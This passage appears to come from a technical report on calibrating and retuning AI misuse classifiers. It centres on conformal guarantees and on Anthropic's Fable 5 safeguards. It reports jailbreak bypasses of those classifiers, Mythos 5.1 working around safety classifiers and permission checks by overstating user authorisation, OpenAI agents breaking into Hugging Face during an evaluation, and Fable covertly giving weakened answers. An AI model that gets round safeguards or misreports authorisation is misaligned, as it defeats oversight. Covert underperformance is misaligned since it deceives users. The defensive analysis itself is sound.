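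Most of the final saving in compute comes from the first stage. In the earlier cascade, the small classifier ran on every exchange and used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, which ran on about 10% of exchanges. Together they used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on all traffic. A probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of exchanges reduces this to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what the earlier cascade used.

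The improvement in refusals is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the fall must therefore come from something other than the cascade, such as newer models, different thresholds or different traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

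People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, which here means an attack that gets the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One vulnerability is too few to establish a rate. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of yielding one or none. A bounty programme can also miss universal jailbreaks. Participants found none for the earlier cascade, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

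### Guarantees and what they assume

Several recent methods promise that a threshold will meet its target. Most of them rely on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares a new case's score with those of known cases. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use it to limit false alarms. With *n* harmless cases, each new case *x* gets the value

*p*(*x*) = ( 1 + number of harmless cases that score at least as high as *x* ) / ( *n* + 1 )

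and the classifier flags it if *p*(*x*) ≤ α. This *p* is not the probability that the case is harmless. If a new harmless case comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of a flag is at most α. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that putting the cases in a different order wouldn't change how probable they are.

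With 10,000 harmless cases and a false-positive budget of 0.1%, at most nine of those cases may score at least as high as a flagged one. The plain quantile leaves ten above the threshold, so the two procedures are almost identical. With fewer than 999 harmless cases, the method can't flag anything at 0.1%. The guarantee holds only on average over possible samples. With 10,000 cases, about 46% of samples would give a threshold with a true false-positive rate above 0.1%.

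Bista and colleagues tested the method on detecting phishing and spam emails with at most 1% false alarms. The ordinary thresholds come from a validation set.

| Model | False alarms, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal | Caught, ordinary threshold | Caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
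| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Ties are a more likely cause of the large gap for Claude than the guarantee, which probably has little to do with it. If the ordinary threshold had flagged under 1% of the 1,705 harmless validation emails, a rate of 4% on similar test emails would be almost impossible by chance. But Claude gave only 11 different scores, so many emails could score exactly at the threshold. Suppose 0.8% of harmless emails score above 0.85 and another 3.2% score exactly 0.85. The 99th percentile is then 0.85, and flagging everything at or above it gives 4% false alarms, while flagging only scores above it gives 0.8%. An operator can avoid this mistake without conformal prediction by flagging only scores strictly above the percentile.

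Coarse scores limit any threshold method. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so the only thresholds available near the budget flagged 0.1% or 1.5% of harmless emails. Averaging three runs at a nonzero temperature produced 105 different scores, and the conformal threshold then caught 73.2% with 0.5% false alarms.

The method can also choose among several responses to a case. Bista and colleagues clear emails with *p* above 0.10, send those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst, and automatically block those at 0.005 or below. If the method's assumptions hold, at most 10% of legitimate emails reach an analyst and at most 0.5% are blocked. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses a related method to decide when a main model should pass a case to a more cautious model or a human expert, while keeping the rate of undesirable outcomes within a set limit.

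The guarantee can fail when the source of harmless cases changes. When BERT was calibrated on the Enron emails and tested on legitimate emails from another collection, its false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. If the old and new distributions differ by ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the false-positive rate can be as high as α + ε. An ε of 0.01 could therefore double a 1% rate and multiply a 0.1% rate by eleven.

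#### Guarantees about missed attacks

Limiting missed attacks requires a sample of attacks instead of harmless cases. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) do this for attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. They label the turn at which each attack succeeds, then choose the least cautious threshold that stops enough of the sampled attacks before they succeed. To guarantee that the system stops 90% of attacks, the threshold must stop at least 55 of 60 sampled attacks, because (60 + 1) × 0.9 = 54.9, which rounds up to 55.

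The number of harmless conversations a threshold stops matters as much as this guarantee, because a threshold that immediately stopped every conversation would also satisfy it. When the researchers allowed 5% of harmless conversations to be stopped, between 3.4% and 12.5% of machine-written attacks still succeeded. For attacks written by people, 19.8% succeeded against an ordinary model and 47.2% against one instructed to be more compliant. Guaranteeing a 90% catch rate on the human attacks would therefore require stopping more than 5% of harmless conversations, which is more than 50 times a budget of 0.1%.

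Some guards give a verdict but no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Jawad and colleagues instead choose among different instructions for the guard. They calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on each candidate's missed-attack rate, discard candidates whose limit exceeds the target, and keep the one that allows the most harmless traffic. Testing many candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each has to pass a stricter test. With 20 candidates and an overall error chance of 10%, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of error. Showing that a candidate misses at most 10% of attacks then takes 51 attacks without a miss, compared with 22 if there were only one candidate.

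The selected instructions kept the guard's miss rate within the target on test data, but some made it block too much harmless content. With a target of at most 10% missed, GPT-4o mini using instructions from the researchers' adaptive search missed only 2% of the planted instructions in one dataset, but blocked 42% of harmless content. With a target of 30%, it missed 20% and blocked 14%.

Guarantees about attacks are harder to rely on than guarantees about false alarms. Last month's harmless traffic may resemble next month's because ordinary users don't change their questions to fool the classifier, but attackers do change their methods. When Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem tested their system on attack strategies missing from the sample, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one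 of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time. Jawad and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover repeated or adaptive attacks.

Some methods don't assume stable traffic. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which adjusts the level of caution as errors become known. This controls the long-run average risk without assumptions about the distribution. It could work for false alarms, because users complain and reviewers can check flagged cases. It is much harder for misses, since an operator may never learn about a harmful exchange that the classifier allowed.

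## Running and retuning classifiers in deployed products

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the fullest public case of extending jailbreak classifiers to new kinds of misuse and then retuning them after deployment. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Fable's classifiers block some of what the model can do.

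Earlier Anthropic models had classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry in general, distillation (using a model's answers to copy its abilities into another model) and frontier AI development. The table shows what these cover in the Fable models up to version 5.2, according to Anthropic's help page.

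| Area | Examples of flagged requests | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Exploits, malware, attack tools | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Frontier AI development | Distributed training systems, AI chip design | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers |

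The apps automatically switch to a weaker model and show the user a notice. Developers who use Fable through the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

### Why a fallback permits a lower threshold

The best threshold under the rule described earlier is lower when false alarms do less harm. They do less harm with a fallback than with a refusal, because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer. Suppose the operator assigns a loss of 10,000 to a miss, 10 to a mistaken refusal and 1 to a mistaken fallback. The best threshold is then about 0.1% with refusals and 0.01% with fallbacks, so a fallback lets the operator accept many more false alarms.

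Fallbacks affect some users much more than others, though. Someone asking about a blood test probably loses little when Opus answers, while a biologist whose problem only Fable can solve loses the whole benefit of the model.

One flag can also affect several answers, because after a switch the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. The original request may then trigger the classifier again. If each exchange had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a conversation of 50 exchanges would have a 22% chance of at least one. Operators whose users have long conversations should therefore measure false alarms per conversation as well as per exchange.

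Attackers can also exploit the fallback model. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, a later version, every successful break ran on the fallback model. That is much better than a break on Fable itself, but the system as a whole still fails when a flag is followed by a harmful answer from Opus.

### The safety margin

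Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks some probably harmless requests on purpose as a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin reduces ordinary misses and gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a harmful request has log-odds of 3 (a score of 95%) and a jailbreak lowers the log-odds by 4, so the score falls to 27%. A threshold of 10% would still catch the request, but a threshold of 50% would not. A jailbreak that lowers the log-odds only slightly may therefore get borderline requests past the classifier, but not clearly dangerous ones.

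*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that it put coverage and robustness first so that it could launch sooner, and left precision for later.

### Hidden limits on AI development

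The classifier for frontier AI development drew a different complaint. At launch, Fable gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user, instead of refusing them or passing them to another model. Anthropic described the policy in the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable would speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban would not stop developers who were willing to break the terms.

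When the company dropped the limits, it explained why it had hidden them. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms.

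This argument has some merit. Each visible block gives an attacker more information about where the boundary lies, and a developer who expects probing will want a wider margin. But secrecy also removes the main way of finding mistakes. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the classifier wrongly flagged the request or the model failed, so nobody reports the false alarm. Anthropic estimates that 0.03% of all traffic is affected, or 300 requests per million, but that figure includes correct flags and doesn't show how many were mistakes.

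Hidden limits also make other measurements unreliable. A laboratory that tests Fable on AI research tasks may record a low score for an ability the model has.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in cybersecurity and biology. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers, which fits the argument that visible safeguards need a wider margin.

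The reversal settled whether Anthropic should tell users about the restriction, but some critics object to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Better calibration can't resolve that objection, because the objection is about which requests should count as harmful.

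### The June suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

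Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. This is the company's own account of a failure in its product, although it says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong.

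Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% is recall on one known attack, measured after the classifier was trained to catch it. It is weak evidence of how well the classifier will catch the next attack, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that tuning a detector to one attack can weaken it against others. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more. In July, some users decided that the model itself had become worse. paddo recounts that an outside benchmark company took a day to show that the model's weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

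#### How much a bypass should matter

Anthropic used the episode to propose a scale for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. In the draft published after the relaunch, Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

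The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, scoring stops and the level is 0. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

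The bypass in the Amazon report would probably score 0 or close to it, if Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic still retrained the classifier and accepted more false alarms for programmers, because it had little choice while the government's order was in force. An agreed scale might make such responses more proportionate, if someone other than the model's developer can check the scores.

### The biology rewrite

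Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because the same work can often serve medicine or weapons and Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a short list of weapons topics was enough. In one exercise, teams of biologists working with language-model experts and Mythos 5 designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without specialists in the field did better than all three teams that had specialists.

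Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company narrowed the block. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the constitution and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should see far fewer of them when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, but Fable still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus.

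The post says the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. Without one, we can't tell from the 85% figure whether the classifier improved. Suppose 100 of 10,000 biology requests are dangerous, and the launch version blocks 99 of them along with 8,901 harmless ones. Here are two possible replacements.

| Version | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Total fallbacks |
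|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 99 | 8,901 | 9,000 |
| Better classifier | 99 | 1,251 | 1,350 |
| Mostly a higher threshold | 60 | 1,290 | 1,350 |

Both replacements cut fallbacks by exactly 85%, but one misses a single dangerous request and the other misses 40. Dangerous requests are so rare that they barely affect the total number of fallbacks.

The definition of a false alarm may have changed too. A rewritten constitution can move a topic from "block" to "allow", and every earlier flag on that topic then counts as a false alarm under the new rules. A fair comparison would run both versions of the classifier on the same cases, labelled under the same rules, and report how many dangerous cases each version catches.

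The rewrite probably improved the classifier, though Anthropic could have shown this by reporting one more number. Detailed examples of harmless content helped Sharma and colleagues' classifiers, and the launch version blocked almost everything in a field, so it had a lot of room for improvement.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, describes a cascade for cybersecurity like the one in Constitutional Classifiers++. The training data contain many long agent tasks, because these make large-scale abuse possible. The biology safeguards did not change.

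The rules changed along with the classifier. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Anthropic also chose a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. Even so, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less purely defensive work than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5.

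Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests puts the classifiers at or near the maximum recall. That is good news, but a saturated test can't show whether the next version is better, and it can't reveal weaknesses in cases that the test lacks. Two details of the other tests also limit what they can show:

- The sample of defensive work came from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. People may bring harder or more unusual tasks to Fable, and those are probably the tasks it is most likely to flag.
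- The sample of vulnerability searches came from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had picked out. A search that the probes overlooked could not enter the sample, so the test can't count misses of that kind.

Language models labelled both samples, so their mistakes affect the results as well.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, which allows a cleaner measurement of what the safeguards cost. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower because of the cyber safeguards, even though the tasks weren't about cybersecurity. If a share *b* of the tasks triggers a block, and a block lowers the chance of success by *d* on average, then

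gap = *b* × *d*

Since *d* can't exceed 1, at least 5.1% of the tasks must have triggered a block, unless chance explains part of the gap. If a block lowered the chance of success by 30 points, because Opus could still do many of the tasks, the share would be 17%. A small loss on a benchmark can therefore come with a much higher rate of false alarms.

According to the help page, Anthropic charges users for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. As of September 2026, it did this for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where its false-positive rates were lowest. Cybersecurity, the fourth category, therefore had the highest rate. The charge makes probing more expensive, and limiting it to these three categories means fewer innocent users pay for a mistake.

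Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the same arrangement of one model under two names, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable. Five months after the first launch, the help page still tells users to expect high fallback rates in routine cybersecurity work and advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

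OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, reports that the model answers harmful requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and needlessly refuses fewer harmless ones. This comparison covers both kinds of error, but the result depends on the model's training as well as on any classifier around it. For example, the two together stop 95% of harmful requests if the model refuses 90% and the classifier catches half of the rest, or if the model refuses half and the classifier catches 90% of the rest. An operator who wanted to use the classifier with another model would need to know how much each contributed.

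Before the launch, OpenAI also described stronger cyber safeguards, including monitoring that can stop an agent's unauthorised activity. It believed, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into the model-sharing platform during an evaluation. Like Anthropic's 99%, this concerns one known case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns in its alignment section that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, a warning that also applies here.

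The most informative figures on Google are still the miss and false-alarm rates in Kramár and colleagues' study of probes for Gemini. These rates are more detailed than anything in Anthropic's text on Fable, but they come from research datasets and cover only cyber misuse. They don't measure how often Gemini blocks real users or how much misuse a product built on it misses.

Readers therefore cannot really compare the three companies' classifiers from these sources. Anthropic reports on its deployed safeguards, OpenAI's overview covers the answers users get, and Google's researchers report on a component. To compare them, a buyer would have to run the same labelled cases through each product.

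### Trying out a new version

An operator can test a new classifier on live traffic before letting it block anything, as Anthropic did for a month with the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system. If an older version is already in use, it should keep blocking while the new one only records scores.

This greatly reduces the labelling needed, because only the cases where the versions disagree can show which is better. In the biology example, the replacement allows 7,650 requests that the launch version blocked. If the improvement came mostly from a higher threshold, 39 of those would be dangerous, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five. If the classifier had really improved, the sample would contain none. Reviewing 1,000 newly allowed requests would therefore have done much to answer the question that the August post leaves open.

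This kind of trial can't reveal harm that both versions miss. Reviewers also often have to judge by the request alone, because Fable never finishes the answers that the old version blocks.

#### Looking for misses

To find harm that every version misses, reviewers have to read traffic that nothing flagged. A purely random sample is inefficient, so it helps to read a larger share of the cases that score just below the threshold and then weight the results. If πᵢ is the chance that case *i* had of being picked for review, then

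estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ, over the harmful cases that reviewers find

Suppose the classifier leaves a million exchanges unflagged, and 10,000 of them score just below the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of those and find 20 harmful ones. Each exchange had a one-in-ten chance of review, so the 20 represent about 200 misses. The reviewers also read 1,000 of the remaining 990,000 and find no harmful ones. A true rate of 0.3% could still produce that result, and it would mean almost 3,000 more misses.

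Successful jailbreaks are probably in this second group, because they work by making the classifier give a low score. Sampling alone will rarely find them, so an operator also needs sources that don't depend on the classifier. Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, invites outsiders to submit jailbreaks through the bug-reporting service HackerOne, and said in June that it was creating a team to monitor important reporting channels around the clock.

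#### Appeals

False alarms are easier to find because the people affected have a reason to complain. Fable users can report a mistaken block with a feedback button, and Anthropic says it uses the reports to narrow its safeguards.

Appeals help reveal which harmless topics a constitution has overlooked, but they can't give an error rate, because many users rephrase the request or give up without reporting anything, and attackers can appeal as easily as legitimate users. Teams also tend to raise thresholds when they retune in response to appeals and to lower them in response to jailbreak reports, as Anthropic's users noticed in July. The operator should use both appeals and jailbreak reports to find new kinds of case, then set the threshold from random samples of flagged and unflagged traffic.

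#### When to retune

A classifier needs a full recheck whenever the main model is updated, even if the classifier itself stays the same. Probes have to be retested on each new model anyway. Each miss is also more harmful when the model is more capable, which is why Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1.

The model itself can also work around a classifier. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and a few related ones made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and no attacker was involved. An operator who upgrades an agent should therefore test whether it tries to get around blocks.

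Changes to the fallback model are easier to forget. Biology requests fell back to Opus 4.8 at launch and now fall back to Opus 5, so blocking the same question withholds less than it did in June. A false alarm therefore does less harm, but a correct flag also gives less protection. New groups of users matter too, because a threshold set on programmers' traffic may flag far too much of a hospital's traffic.

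### Different thresholds for verified professionals

Retuning a classifier can't distinguish a penetration tester from an intruder who types the same words, but evidence about the user can. Suppose 10,000 people send an identical request and 500 of them are intruders, so each person has a 5% probability of being an intruder. If they all apply for verification, which approves 90% of legitimate users and 1% of intruders, that probability falls to about 0.06% for those approved.

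| Group | Legitimate users | Intruders | Share who are intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 8,550 | 5 | 0.06% |
| Not verified | 950 | 495 | 34% |

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.1%. The system should then allow the request from verified users and block it from everyone else, which it could not do using a single score for the text. But the check has to be strict. If it approved 10% of intruders, 0.58% of verified users would be intruders, and the system would have to block all verified users again.

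Anthropic's September system card describes a Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes the biology safeguards for vetted people and organisations, and a Cyber Verification Program, which then covered Opus but not Mythos. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through both programmes. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

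The model itself is a poor substitute for user verification. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Verified users still need monitoring, because a stolen or misused account would give an attacker everything that verification unlocks. That monitoring needs a threshold set on verified users' own traffic, since security professionals send far more requests that resemble attacks than the public does.
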